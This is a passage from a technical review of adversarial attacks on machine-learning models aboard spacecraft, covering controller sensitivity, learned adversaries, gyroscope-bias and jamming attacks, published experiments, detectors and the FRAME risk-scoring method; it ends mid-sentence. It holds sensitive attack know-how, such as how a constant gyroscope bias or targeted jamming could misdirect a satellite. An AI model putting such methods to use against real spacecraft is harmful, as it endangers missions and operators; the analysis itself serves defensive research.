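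Full torque accelerates the satellite by 0.002 / 0.0428 = 0.047 radians per second squared, so one second of wrong full torque leaves it turning at about 2.7 degrees per second. If the next command reverses the torque, the satellite stops after another second, about 2.7 degrees from where it started. If the wrong torque continues, the wheel reaches its momentum limit after 30 / 2 = 15 seconds. By then the satellite has turned through about 300 degrees and is rotating at 0.030 / 0.0428 = 0.70 radians per second, or about 40 degrees per second. The wheel can't accelerate the satellite any further in that direction, but it can still slow it down if the commands become correct again.

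These figures depend on the axis and on the wheel. About the satellite's long axis, the inertia is only 0.00985 kg m², so each second of full torque would add nearly 12 degrees per second. The wheel's capacity is also uncertain. The maximum speed and inertia that Djebko and colleagues list for the wheel imply a capacity of about 97 mN m s. At full torque, the wheel would reach that limit in 49 seconds and leave the satellite turning at about 130 degrees per second on the first axis. The real InnoCube could not have reached even 40 degrees per second on that axis, because its operators limited the wheel to 1,500 revolutions per minute, enough to turn the satellite at about 12 degrees per second from rest.

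InnoCube's PD controller multiplies the sine of half the attitude error angle by a proportional gain of 0.00399 N m. A false attitude error of 1 degree therefore changes the torque command by 0.00399 × sin(0.5°) = 0.000035 N m, about 1.7 per cent of full torque. The attitude reading would have to be wrong by about 60 degrees to produce full torque on its own. The controller is more sensitive to false rotation rates. An error of 1 degree per second changes the command by about 13 per cent of full torque, and an error of less than 8 degrees per second is enough to produce full torque.

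For a neural network, the corresponding figure is its local sensitivity, or local Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number L for which

‖π(o + δ) − π(o)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every δ within the budget. If commands are expressed as fractions of full torque, the PD controller's L for a small false attitude is about 2. A network with an L of 20 for the same input could turn a false error of 1 degree into a change of 17 per cent of full torque. That network is invented. The real value for any network has to be computed from its weights, and at many different observations, because a network may respond steeply near its target and hardly at all elsewhere. Gradient searches give a lower limit for the worst change in the command, since a better search might find a larger one. Upper limits need the certified bounds discussed in a later section.

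Even a very sensitive network can't command more torque than the wheel can exert. LeLaR's outputs are fractions of full torque between −1 and 1, so the largest possible error in one command is full torque in one direction when the correct command was full torque in the other.

A known L would also make testing simpler. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds a bounded error directly to the command. If false inputs can change a command by at most Lε, they can do no more harm than such an attacker who can add errors of up to Lε. An engineer could therefore get a cautious estimate of the damage by simulating the worst torque errors of that size, without searching for false observations. The same test covers a reaction wheel that carries out its commands slightly inaccurately.

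### The whole manoeuvre

One wrong torque rarely matters much, because the next command can correct it. Researchers model a sequence of commands as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s and the controller takes an action a. The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the controller receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

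Zhang and colleagues (2020) add an attacker to this model and call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s in the controller's input with a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually every state within ε of s. The controller chooses its command based on ŝ, but the satellite's next state depends on s and that command, so the false reading affects the satellite only through the command.

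The controller's total future reward against the best possible attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The attacker checks every permitted false state. For each, the attacker works out which action the policy would take, where that action would lead from the true state, and how much reward the controller could still collect from there. The attacker then picks the false state that leaves the least reward. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the attacker solves it by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which Zhang and colleagues prove will converge. Because the equation includes future rewards, the best attack may begin with a command that does no immediate harm but leaves the satellite badly placed for the next one.

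The same paper limits how much reward the attacker can take away:

loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rmax · D

Rmax is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. D, the total variation distance, measures how far a permitted false state can shift the probabilities of the policy's actions, from 0 for no shift to 1 for a complete change. LeLaR's developers trained its wheel network with γ = 0.95, which gives a limit of 762 × Rmax × D. But no controller with that discount can lose more than 40 × Rmax, so the limit is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.05. It can show that a policy is safe when false states hardly change its actions, but it doesn't help predict the damage when they change them more.

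Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a system as complicated as a robot or a satellite. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a practical substitute. If the controller's policy is fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker's task becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every reward for the controller is a penalty for the attacker. A second neural network can learn to solve this problem by trial and error. It reads the true state and outputs a change to each input, which the software clips to stay within the budget.

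The team tried this on simulated walking and running robots whose controllers were trained with PPO, the algorithm LeLaR's training was based on. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs. All attacks on a given robot had the same budget, measured after scaling the inputs. The "largest change" column shows results for the maximal action difference attack, which changes each command as much as it can, regardless of the consequences.

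| Robot | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Largest change at each step | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |

Random noise reduced the Ant robot's reward by about 7 per cent, while the learned adversary made it run the wrong way. Hopper, which has only 11 inputs, lost four-fifths of its reward, so having few inputs is not much protection, even though the argument from weighted sums suggests it should be. The sizes of these losses probably don't carry over to satellites, because a walking robot can fall over after a few bad steps, whereas a satellite at rest stays roughly where it is until something turns it.

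The gap between the last two columns shows how much an attacker gains by planning ahead. A Walker2d controller in the 2020 paper shows this even more clearly. It lost only 3 per cent of its reward when the attacker made each command as wrong as possible, but 80 per cent under the robust Sarsa attack. In that attack, the attacker first learns to estimate the long-run value of every action, then chooses the false state that makes the controller take the action with the lowest value. The largest error in a command is evidently not always the most harmful one. Results also vary between controllers trained in the same way, since the Walker2d controller in the table lost 36 per cent, rather than 3 per cent, when each command was made as wrong as possible.

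An attacker can train a learned adversary without access to the controller's weights or gradients, but must run the controller many times to do so. Nobody could do that unnoticed on a satellite in orbit, so the attacker would need a good simulator and either a copy of the network or a close substitute.

#### Choosing the moment

An attacker who wants to avoid detection may interfere at only a few steps. Lin and colleagues, cited in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, describe such an attacker, who plans a series of false observations to lure the agent into a chosen state. The attacker can choose when to interfere by comparing the long-run values of the best and worst available actions in each state and attacking only where they differ widely.

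The size of the error can depend heavily on when the wrong command arrives. If the hypothetical satellite is at rest, one second of wrong full torque turns it about 2.7 degrees off target, provided the controller corrects it at once. The error is larger if the satellite is in the middle of a large turn, rotating at 10 degrees per second, and its controller waits until the last possible moment to brake at full torque. If the attacker reverses the first second of braking, the satellite speeds up to 12.7 degrees per second and overshoots its target by about 23 degrees, more than eight times the error that the same torque causes at rest. The satellite will still turn back, so the overshoot is serious only if something depends on where it points during those seconds, such as a short pass over a ground station or a camera that must not face the Sun.

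#### How small errors add up

Torque changes the satellite's rotation rate, and the rate changes its attitude, so an uncorrected torque error causes an attitude error that grows with the square of time. The torque error of 1.7 per cent in the PD example would turn the satellite by about 84 degrees in a minute if nothing opposed it. Normally, the measured attitude changes as the satellite turns, and the controller applies torque to oppose the motion. If the false error stays fixed at 1 degree, the satellite settles 1 degree away from its target.

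The error can keep growing only if the false reading keeps moving further from the true value. The state-adversarial model rules this out for any single input, because the false state must lie within ε of the true one. But an attacker who alters a sensor reading before it reaches the estimation software is less restricted. LeLaR's software calculated attitude by adding up gyroscope readings, so a tiny constant error in each reading would have made the attitude error grow steadily. To cover this case, an analyst has to treat the stored attitude estimate as part of the system under attack and apply the budget to the gyroscope reading instead.

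### Harm that any controller would suffer

Suppose an attacker adds a constant 0.0001 radians per second to the gyroscope reading of a satellite that calculates its attitude only from its gyroscope, as InnoCube did during the LeLaR experiments. The error directly changes the PD controller's command by less than 0.1 per cent of full torque, which is too small for InnoCube's wheels to produce. But the altered reading is zero only when the satellite is turning at 0.0001 radians per second in the opposite direction, so the controller treats that rotation as no rotation. After 15 minutes the satellite points 0.0001 × 900 = 0.09 radians, or 5.2 degrees, away from its target, while the recorded error is still near zero.

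Any controller that holds the measured attitude steady, including a neural network, would produce the same 5.2 degrees. A simple limit on the gyroscope reading wouldn't catch the attack, because LeLaR's developers gave this axis random constant errors with a typical size three and a half times as large when they modelled the gyroscope for training. A second source of attitude data, such as a star tracker, would catch the attack.

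Some of the harm from a false reading would also occur with a conventional (PD) controller, and the rest is specific to the network. Running both controllers in the same simulator with the same false readings shows how much harm the network adds under that particular attack. This isn't quite a fair comparison of the two designs, because readings chosen to fool the network may happen to have little effect on the PD controller. A fair test would also search for the worst readings for each controller and compare the results.

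InnoCube's two controllers illustrate how harm could be network-specific. The PD controller uses only the attitude error and the rotation rate, while LeLaR's network has 25 more inputs for wheel speeds, the magnetic field and its own last command. A false magnetometer reading can't change the PD controller's torque, so any change it causes in the network's torque is network-specific. Harm would also be network-specific if it came from the network responding excessively to an attitude error that both controllers use.

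In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish weaknesses of the neural network from weaknesses of the policy itself. They illustrate the second with an agent that moves around a grid towards a goal and has to avoid traps. The agent looks up its moves in a table instead of using a neural network, and without an attack its moves are the best possible. An attacker who can shift its observed position by one square still repeatedly drives it into a trap. A policy that also used past observations reached the goal almost as well as if there had been no attack.

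General harm can therefore sometimes be avoided. A controller that stores its past actions and sensor readings may detect that a new reading can't be right. LeLaR's network can compare two consecutive states, which might reveal a sudden jump, but a slow false drift looks the same as real motion over so short a time.

Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to chosen inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. For InnoCube's PD controller, the worst combination is a false attitude error and a false rotation rate with the same sign. An error of 1 degree combined with 1 degree per second changes the command by about 15 per cent of full torque. The advantage of the PD controller is that anyone can work out this worst case from the formula and design for it.

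The distinction also affects which defences are worth using. Retraining may make a network less sensitive to a false magnetometer reading, but no amount of retraining will enable a controller to detect a small constant gyroscope error if it has nothing to compare the gyroscope with.

### A radio that chooses the wrong channel

An anti-jamming agent chooses from a list of channels, so a small false input either changes its choice or has no immediate effect. A deep Q-network picks the channel a with the highest estimated long-run value, Q(o, a). The attack succeeds as soon as

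Q(o + δ, b) > Q(o + δ, a)

for some channel b other than a, the one the agent would otherwise have picked. What matters is how far ahead the best channel is. If two channels have almost equal values, a tiny change is enough to switch the agent from one to the other, though the switch may then do little harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent assigns channel 1 a value of 5.0 and channel 2 a value of 4.6, and that each extra decibel of received power on channel 1 lowers that channel's value by 0.2. An attacker who adds slightly more than 2 decibels on channel 1 makes the agent move to channel 2, and can then jam channel 2 at full power. Data packets fail to arrive, and the agent has to choose again from readings that the attacker still influences. If the transmitter and receiver choose separately, they may end up on different channels and lose the link. If the link carries commands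 to the satellite, operators can't switch the agent off until the link recovers.

An attacker outside the satellite can add power to a channel but can hardly remove any, so the PGD search has to clip each change in received power to between 0 and ε, instead of between −ε and ε. This gives the attacker fewer options than the usual experiments assume.

Part of this harm could occur without a neural network. A simple rule that leaves any channel whose power exceeds a threshold would also leave channel 1 if the attacker transmitted strongly enough. The harm is specific to the neural network if, for example, extra power on channel 5 raises the value the agent assigns to channel 2 for no physical reason. The attacker could then steer the agent without transmitting on either of the channels it is choosing between.

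The closest experiments concern video games and driving. Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that a deep Q-network that won every point at Pong lost every point when PGD changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. Images have far more inputs than a spectrum reading, so the simulated driving agent in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) is a better comparison. It had 25 inputs and chose among five manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or slowing down. Attacking it at every time step with FGSM, a one-step method that does no planning, cut its average reward on a motorway from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. However, the attacker could change all 25 inputs freely, which someone with a radio transmitter could not do to a satellite's spectrum reading.

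### Inputs that delay the command

A command can also be wrong because it arrives late. LeLaR's network offers an attacker little opportunity to cause delays, but other designs take longer on some inputs than on others. Examples are a network that stops early when an input looks easy and a planner that searches until it finds a good enough plan. An attacker can let J stand for the computing time of such a design and look for inputs that make it as long as possible.

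If the computation misses its deadline, the effect depends on what the software does until the next command is ready. If the software repeats the last command and that command was full torque, the hypothetical satellite gains another 2.7 degrees per second with every missed cycle. If it commands zero torque, the satellite keeps rotating at its current rate, and at 10 degrees per second it turns another 10 degrees before the controller can act.

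Delay can harm any controller. With InnoCube's PD gains and the inertia used above, the usual linear stability calculation gives a maximum delay of about three seconds. Beyond that, the corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the swings they should damp, and the satellite oscillates more and more widely. McAmis and colleagues found a jump in pointing error between their two timing attacks on a single star tracker, which is consistent with such a threshold, although their satellite and controller were different. No such formula exists for a neural network, so its developers would have to find the limit by adding delays in the simulator.

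## What experiments have shown so far

Researchers have attacked only a handful of machine-learning models designed for spacecraft. Most of those models estimate or recognise something while other software issues the commands, so they are not onboard control models in the strict sense. In nearly every experiment, the attacker could change the model's inputs or training directly in software, which skips the hardest part of a real attack.

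### Two attacks inside NASA flight software

Earlier studies attacked space-related models outside any flight software. To show how an attacker's program could interfere with a model on board, Thummala and colleagues ran two attacks in a simulation that combined cFS with OnAIR, a NASA platform for testing machine-learning programs alongside it.

#### Raising the learning rate

The target of one attack was a navigation model trained on data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket, which had carried landing sensors for NASA. The model predicted one component of the vehicle's change in velocity from other velocities and angles. It was a linear regressor, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and not a neural network. Its training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights θ after each example:

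θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∇J(θₜ)

J is the squared prediction error and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The team's malware changed η to a value between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model.

| Learning rate | Attacked? | Mean squared error (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No | 0 |
| 0.05 | No | 3 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | No | 1.28 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | No | 3.46 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.62 | Yes | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
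| 0.80 | Yes | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.85 | Yes | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.90 | Yes | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

These enormous errors come from a familiar property of the training method. For a weighted sum, one step multiplies the error on the current example by 1 − η‖x‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. If η‖x‖² is greater than 2, the step overshoots and the error grows, and over many steps it can become enormous. When the inputs are scaled to a typical size of 1, ‖x‖² is roughly the number of inputs, so a model with ten inputs would reach this threshold at a learning rate of about 0.2. The unattacked model had already failed at 0.05. The experiment therefore shows that a bad learning rate ruins training, whether or not an attacker chose it.

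The damage would also be easy to detect. A mean squared error of 8.8 × 10²⁵ corresponds to a typical error of about 9 trillion in the units of the prediction. Any check for impossible changes in velocity would reveal it, as would even a brief test of the retrained model.

The malware altered a training setting, not the training data. Thummala and colleagues call this data poisoning, which fits in the broad sense that the attack corrupts retraining, but the experiment doesn't show whether a few false training records could mislead a model. The scenario also assumes that the attacker has broken into the ground systems and can rewrite the spacecraft's storage. An attacker with that access could replace the model's weights instead, and could choose errors small enough to look plausible. No simulated vehicle acted on the bad predictions, so their effect on a vehicle's path is unknown.

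#### Adding noise to landing images

The other attack used NASA's video of the Perseverance rover's descent to Mars. The team took the part in which the rover's navigation system was looking for a safe landing spot and split it into frames. A classifier trained to recognise craters stood in for the navigation system. Malware added Poisson noise to each frame before the classifier received it.

Poisson noise replaces a pixel of brightness x with a random number whose average is x and whose typical deviation is √x. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel of 128 would typically change by about 11. Cameras produce the same kind of noise in dim light because photons arrive at random. Before the attack, the classifier identified unsafe landing spots with more than 50 per cent confidence. Afterwards it failed to identify the craters, although Thummala and colleagues give no accuracy figure.

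Thummala and colleagues say they chose Poisson noise for simplicity and that FGSM, a gradient method, would have been harder for operators to see. They did not search for the most harmful noise, so their test was not an evasion attack of the kind that gradient methods produce. The result shows that this classifier was fragile, and a deteriorating camera might have made it fail too.

The experiment is more useful for showing how an attack could reach the model. The attacker's program sat between the camera and the model on the cFS software bus. Vanlyssel and colleagues later substituted false star-tracker readings on the same bus. Together, the two studies make a good case that malicious software on board could feed a model false data, but neither shows what a learned controller would then do.

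### A camera-guided approach to Jason-1

The most detailed work comes from City St George's, University of London, with funding from ESA. In *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) simulated a "chaser" spacecraft that uses a camera to approach the satellite Jason-1. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, estimates Jason-1's pose (its position and attitude relative to the camera). It outputs three numbers for position and six for attitude. The team used 32,500 computer-generated pictures from 13 simulated approaches. On the one-fifth of the pictures kept back for testing, the network's average error was 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees.

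The attack used FGSM to alter the digital image after the camera had taken it. The attacker needed the network's weights to compute the gradient, and also needed the true pose, because the attack increases the error measured against it. A simulator provides the true pose, but a real attacker would have to estimate it. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 changed each one by about 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale. An ε of 0.5 is half the range and would be obvious to anyone viewing the image.

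To test the effect on navigation, the team added a simple guidance rule that moved the spacecraft according to the network's estimates. The spacecraft started 60 metres from Jason-1 and had to reach a point 10 metres from it, give or take a metre. The attack began at one of six distances, from 60 metres down to 10, and lasted for 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive frames, giving 24 combinations for each ε.

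| ε | Approaches that missed, out of 24 | Detector accuracy, simulated images | Detector accuracy, laboratory images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 96.9 to 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 99.98 to 100% | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 99.96 to 99.98% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13 | 99.98 to 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 100% | 100% |

Long attacks that began close to the target did the most harm. At an ε of 0.05, an attack on five frames never caused a miss, while an attack on 20 frames caused one from every starting distance except 60 metres. Wang and colleagues conclude that more than 15 attacked frames within the last 30 metres will usually make the approach fail. That holds for three of the five values of ε. At 0.01 the approach never failed, and at 0.1 it failed once in six attempts.

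The attack at 0.1 was twice as strong as the one at 0.05 but caused only a fifth as many misses, and the paper doesn't explain why. FGSM's single step may have overshot the most harmful images, or the difference may be chance, since there is only one result for each combination. Either way, FGSM is probably a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do to this network.

In *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, the university's news article on the study, Quadir describes the altered images as visibly indistinguishable from real ones. That description best fits the faintest attack, which never caused a miss. At a strength of 0.05, the attack changed each pixel by about 13 steps out of 255, which may well be visible as grain against a black sky.

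The guidance rule is also much simpler than real spacecraft motion, with no inertia or thrusters. As printed, it calculates each new position from the estimated one, so an error in the estimate directly displaces the spacecraft. A real navigation filter would compare each estimate with the expected motion and might reject a sudden jump of several metres. The experiment does close the loop, since each false estimate changes what the camera photographs next. But the network only supplies the estimates, and a conventional controller given the same false ones could also go off course.

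Wang and colleagues believed their study was the first on attacks against spacecraft pose estimation, but Thummala and colleagues cite an earlier one by Khadka and colleagues. Later related work includes *A Filtering Algorithm for Spacecraft Detection to Resist Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which concerns a model that detects spacecraft in images.

#### The explanation-based detector

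The City team's detector uses SHAP values to examine how the network reached its estimate. These values are based on a game-theory method for dividing a payoff fairly among players. They give each input feature a share of the credit for the prediction, according to how much the prediction changes when that feature is present. An attacked image may produce a believable pose but an unusual spread of credit across the features.

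The team calculated shares for a layer near the end of the network that has only 1,000 neurons, because calculating one for every pixel and colour would mean more than a million values per output. The calculation compares the current image with 1,000 ordinary ones. With nine outputs, this gives 9,000 values per image. A second network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, uses these values to classify the input as attacked or clean. The team trained it on equal numbers of attacked and clean examples.

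LSTMs often process sequences in time, but according to the paper, this one reads the nine outputs for a single image. It therefore assesses each frame separately and could not detect that Jason-1 had apparently jumped five metres since the last one. Quadir and ResearchPlus, which published a summary of the project, both say instead that the LSTM looks for inconsistencies between successive images.

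In the simulated approaches, the detector's reported average accuracy was 99.21 per cent, although the figures in the paper's table average about 99.5 per cent. Its errors were concentrated at an ε of 0.01, where the attacks were harmless, so on these results it would have caught nearly all the harmful frames.

The detector will probably do worse in practice, because it trained on FGSM attacks with the same five values of ε used in the test, and no attacker tried to fool both networks at once. The accuracy figure also combines missed attacks with false alarms. If each clean frame had a one-in-five chance of starting an attack, as the test description suggests, about 60 per cent of the frames were under attack. Almost none would be on a real mission, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 25 false alarms in an approach of 2,500 frames.

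#### Laboratory tests

The team then built a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1 and photographed it with a real camera on a robot arm. They retrained the pose network on matching computer-generated images, blacked out the background of the photographs, and applied FGSM to the image files. The attack shifted the estimated position considerably but the attitude by less than about one degree. The detector's reported average fell to 96.29 per cent. The attack was still digital, and Wang and colleagues write that ways to carry it out physically remain to be explored.

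ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), a summary of the whole project, describes how the team calculated an FGSM pattern and projected it onto the model satellite. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.) The detector was right 80 per cent of the time, which the summary attributes to possible differences in lighting and to the way the camera resizes and adjusts its images.

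This is the only physical attack among the spacecraft experiments. The summary gives the detector's accuracy but not the change in the estimated pose, so it is unclear whether the projected pattern misled the network at all. Sunlight on a satellite would also be much harder to outshine than the light in a laboratory, and the attacker would need to know what the chaser's camera was seeing at that moment.

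### A learned controller for landing on Mars

The same project included the experiment that comes closest to an attack on an onboard control model, also described in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024). A simulated lander descends to Mars using only camera images. Three DRL agents fly it in turn, one above 400 metres, one from 400 down to 30 metres, and one for the last 30 metres. The active agent outputs the engine commands. Without an attack, all 300 test landings succeeded.

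The team attacked the images with FGSM from a random moment until touchdown. At an ε of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, every landing still succeeded. ESA reports that the success rate fell as ε rose and that stronger attacks could lead to poor performance, but its summary doesn't give the number of failed landings.

The attack did not harm the landings, but the Pong-playing network that Zhang and colleagues attacked lost every point at the same ε. The comparison is unfair because Zhang and colleagues used PGD, which usually finds more harmful changes than FGSM does. A stronger search might make the lander fail too.

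The team also tried shorter attacks of 30 time steps, after which the lander received true images again but might be somewhere it had never been in training. With these attacks, accuracy fell from 96.06 to 90.16 per cent for an LSTM detector and from 97.89 to 92.92 per cent for a transformer, another type of network for sequences. A detector that learns what normal operation looks like can evidently mistake an unfamiliar situation for an attack. That would be a problem on a satellite, where an unfamiliar state usually means something has already gone wrong.

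The experiment shows that false inputs can degrade a learned spacecraft controller in a closed loop. It is weaker evidence about attitude control, because LeLaR's 39 inputs give an attacker far fewer values to alter than an image does, and because a satellite can usually correct a bad turn, while a lander gets one attempt.

Neither part of the project tested what a spacecraft should do after an alarm. ESA lists this as future work. Ziwei Wang, lead author on the Jason-1 study, told Quadir that detection helps but the main aim is to reduce the harm an attack does.

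### Jammers that learn

Experiments on radios controlled by machine learning give the attacker a more realistic kind of access, because the attacker acts through the radio channel instead of editing the model's inputs. In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) used deep reinforcement learning to train both an agent that chooses which channel to use and a jammer that tries to make the agent choose wrongly as often as possible. Each side can retrain as the other changes its behaviour. The study also tests three defences for the agent.

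Such a jammer needs some measure of how well it is doing. In earlier work, the jammer learned from the victim's reward, which an outsider would not normally know. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) addresses this problem with a jammer that listens at regular intervals to find out what its victims are doing.

These jammers can block an agent with a sensible policy by predicting its next channel, so they do not necessarily exploit a flaw in the agent's network. Testing the same jammer against a simple hopping rule would show how much of the harm is specific to the network.

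The experiments concern wireless networks in general, and it isn't clear that anyone has repeated them with a satellite's agent. A ground-based jammer would have to learn under worse conditions than in the experiments, especially against a satellite in low orbit, because it could practise on the satellite for only minutes at a time.

*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on models that authenticate satellites by "fingerprints" in their radio signals. A successful attack could make a receiver accept signals from the wrong transmitter, but the model sends no commands to a spacecraft.

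### What drones, aircraft and robots add

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a learned satellite attitude controller, even in simulation. Developers do test such controllers for robustness, but against random errors. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) describes a controller tested in a simulation with injected random noise and also run on representative flight hardware. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability. Zhang and colleagues' simulated robots coped far better with random noise than with a learned adversary, so passing a noise test gives little assurance that a controller would withstand an attack. Preliminary landing simulations by Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, suggest the same.

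Drones are the nearest substitute for satellites, since they also run learned controllers on small computers and depend on sensors that an attacker may be able to reach. The City group developed its detector on drones first. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) describes an LSTM detector for a learned drone guidance system, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Methods and detectors carry over to satellites fairly well, but the damage figures don't, because a drone flies among obstacles and close to the ground.

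In drone research, *ASGARD* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the sensor readings that feed a learned controller from attacks that alter the controller's output, for instance through a software flaw that lets the attacker overwrite the command in memory. An attack on the output works equally well against a PD controller. On a satellite, a compromised reaction wheel could have the same effect as an altered command.

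In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a learned controller was tested over 1,000 simulated trials. It strayed from its path by an average of 2.29 metres under random disturbances and 2.77 metres under adversarial ones, an increase of only 21 per cent. But this controller had trained against an adversary, and the disturbances changed how the aircraft behaved, not what its sensors reported. The result is therefore better evidence about a satellite whose mass or wheels differ from the simulation than about one with a falsified gyroscope.

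Attacks on standard DRL agents have advanced well beyond FGSM. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack, tested on robotic manipulation, that leaves out unnecessary changes and steers the victim towards states where it is vulnerable. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one in which each change depends on the previous ones, because earlier methods linked them only weakly. Such an attack could work well against a satellite, where readings that drift smoothly are less likely to trigger a fault response than readings that jump. None of the spacecraft experiments has tested a comparable attack, so they may underestimate what a capable attacker with full access could do, although they probably overestimate the threat from an attacker without that access.

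### The evidence compared

In the table, "perception" covers any model that estimates or recognises something, and "control" covers any model whose output is a command. A loop is closed if the model's output affects its later inputs.

| Experiment | Model's task | Loop | Attack | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thummala and colleagues, learning rate | Perception (change in velocity) | Open | Digital, through a training setting | Simulated flight software, recorded flight data |
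| Thummala and colleagues, noise | Perception (craters) | Open | Digital, random | Simulated flight software, recorded video |
| Wang and colleagues, approach to Jason-1 | Perception (pose) | Closed, with a fixed guidance rule | Digital, FGSM | Simulation |
| Wang and colleagues, scale model | Perception (pose) | Open | Digital, FGSM | Real camera in a laboratory |
| ESA, projector | Perception (pose) | Open | Physical, projected FGSM pattern | Real camera in a laboratory |
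| ESA, Mars landing | Control (engines) | Closed | Digital, FGSM | Simulation |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues, learned jammer | Control (radio channel) | Closed | Simulated jamming | Simulation, not specific to satellites |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Control (flight path) | Closed | Digital, disturbed aircraft model | Simulation |

No row in the table combines a learned controller with a physical attack or with real hardware, and none involves a spacecraft in flight. No known publication reports an attack on a learned controller in orbit, whether by a hostile party or by researchers with permission. Peled and colleagues compiled a list of incidents that includes experiments on real satellites and excludes purely theoretical attacks. A research demonstration would therefore have qualified, yet they still class adversarial machine learning as a prospective threat. Their list depends on public reports,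 so it would not contain a secret operation. There have also been very few opportunities for such an attack, because few satellites have flown a learned controller.

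## How the risk was scored, and whether control models deserve priority

Nobody has published an attack on a learned attitude controller, so Shigol and colleagues could not base their ranking on published examples. Instead they used FRAME, which scores attacks by combining a questionnaire about the system with success rates from the research literature. Their scores do not show that onboard control models are at greater risk than other satellite models. There are better reasons to study control models early, but those reasons are much stronger for some controllers than for others.

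### How FRAME calculates a score

In *FRAME* (2025), Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, who all later worked on the satellite assessment, describe a method for ranking attacks on any kind of machine-learning system. It gives each of more than 70 attack variants a score from 0 to 10. The variants differ in the attacker's goal, such as evasion or poisoning, and in how much of the model the attacker can see.

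First, someone who knows the system chooses a type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers 33 questions, which ChatGPT rewords to suit the system. This person needs no knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Eleven questions ask how much damage various outcomes would do, for example if the model gave wrong outputs for inputs chosen by the attacker. Eighteen ask about conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as how easily the attacker could change the model's inputs or how often the owner retrains it. The other four describe the model and its data. FRAME then converts the answers about damage and conditions into numbers between 0 and 1.

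Each attack depends on some of the 18 conditions, which Shapira and colleagues call feasibility factors. FRAME multiplies the scores of the factors that the attack needs:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

An attack therefore scores higher if it needs few conditions and the system meets them well. FRAME calculates F separately for digital attacks, in which the attacker edits data, and for physical attacks, in which the attacker changes something in the model's surroundings. It then rescales F to lie between 0 and 1:

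N = (log F − log Fmin) / (log Fmax − log Fmin)

Fmin and Fmax are the values of F for the least and most feasible attacks on the same system. (FRAME adds a tiny constant to F to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a digital attack needs three conditions scored 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product, F, is 0.1. If Fmin is 0.0001 and Fmax is 0.4, N is about 0.83.

FRAME then looks up how often similar attacks have worked. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract success rates from papers published since 2010 in a list of leading conferences and journals. If no record matches both the attack and the system, FRAME loosens the criteria step by step and gives looser matches less weight. Multiplying N by the success rate gives the likelihood of the attack. For the invented attack, a success rate of 0.9 gives a likelihood of 0.75. When an attack is possible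 both digitally and physically, FRAME combines the two likelihoods as

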